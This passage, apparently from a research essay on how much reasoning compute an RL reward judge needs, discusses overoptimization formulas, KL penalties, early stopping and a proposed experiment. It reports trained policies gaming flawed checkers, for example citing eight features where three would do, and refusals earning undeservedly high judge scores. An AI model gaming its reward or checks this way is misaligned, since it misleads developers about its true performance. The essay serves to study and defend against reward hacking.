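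Optimization also makes old measurements of the judge unreliable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robot policies, describes how training shifts a policy towards the cases its checker gets wrong, so a single correction stops working after the next round of training. By the same logic, a reasoning budget that was sufficient at step 100 may be too small at step 1,000.

The most direct evidence is Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which higher judge effort was associated with better policies, though the judges also differed in their training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the stronger judge also held off the decline on HealthBench, but it was a different model from the weaker judge.

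### The case for spending elsewhere

Extra compute helps only with errors that a judge can correct by reasoning longer. Suppose that in the invented example, 0.2 of the 0.25 in β comes from flaws that remain however long the judge reasons. Unlimited judge compute would then move the peak from 147 candidates to about 1,400, rather than to 24 million.

Such flaws can lie in the criterion itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a task in which a policy explains a decision by citing the features behind it, and an exact checker can score every explanation. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, a flaw that more computation would not have fixed. The policy learned to cite far too many features, in one case eight when three would do. After 150 steps, its score from the flawed checker was 0.940, while its true score had fallen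 from 0.731 to 0.667.

In the same experiments, an ordinary language-model judge was good enough without such strengthening for a training run of that length. The policy trained on its scores reached a true score of 0.865, almost the same as the 0.871 from training on the exact checker.

Developers can also retrain the judge during the run. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if k successive judges each supervise an equal part of the distance:

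gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a single judge gives a gold reward that is back to zero once the policy has moved to d = 7.4. Halving β would raise it to 3.7, but using four successive judges with the original β would raise it to 5.1. The calculation assumes that every new judge is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Each round also requires new labels for the policy's latest answers. Retraining won't remove a judge's flaw if the labels come from a model that shares it, as they would have if gpt-oss-120b had labelled the invented refusals.

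Stopping training earlier or keeping the policy close to its starting point takes less compute than strengthening the judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) lists limits on policy change among the defences against reward hacking, along with training methods that favour solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference. But results for these limits are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a verdict-only judge, the weakest penalty gave by far the best result, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Those policies had not yet moved far enough for a weaker penalty to hurt them. Early stopping is more dependable, but developers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop,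 and the refusals in the Meta and Yale experiment received undeservedly high scores on the one available.

On this evidence, a judge's accuracy has to improve as the policy is optimized harder, unless developers limit the optimization. This doesn't show that longer reasoning is the way to improve accuracy, because the measured effects on the peak come from better training data and larger judges, not from longer reasoning by an otherwise unchanged judge.

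### The missing experiment

An experiment that varies both judge effort and training length would settle this. It would use one judge with fixed weights and change only its reasoning budget, for example 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens per verdict. Policies with the same starting point would train against each version of the judge for several thousand steps. Each saved checkpoint would serve as the end of a shorter run, so testing different training lengths would require no separate runs. Five random seeds per budget would make 20 runs.

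Wang's maths problems would be an easy place to start, because researchers could score every checkpoint with an answer key that the judge doesn't see. For an open-ended task such as essay writing, people would have to rate the answers without knowing which judge had trained the policy. Rating 100 answers at each of six checkpoints in twenty runs would take 12,000 ratings. Twenty runs on the scale of the Meta and Yale experiment would also take more than 150,000 processor-hours, which may be why nobody has published such a study.

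The researchers would record the KL divergence at each checkpoint and estimate α and β separately for every budget. If β kept falling as the budget grew, the fitted curve would show how much extra reasoning a longer run needs. If β stopped falling after the first few hundred tokens, the remaining flaws would be ones that reasoning can't fix. Further runs could keep the budget at 250 tokens and use the saved compute to retrain the judge with fresh labels, to test whether retraining or extra reasoning delays the peak longer.
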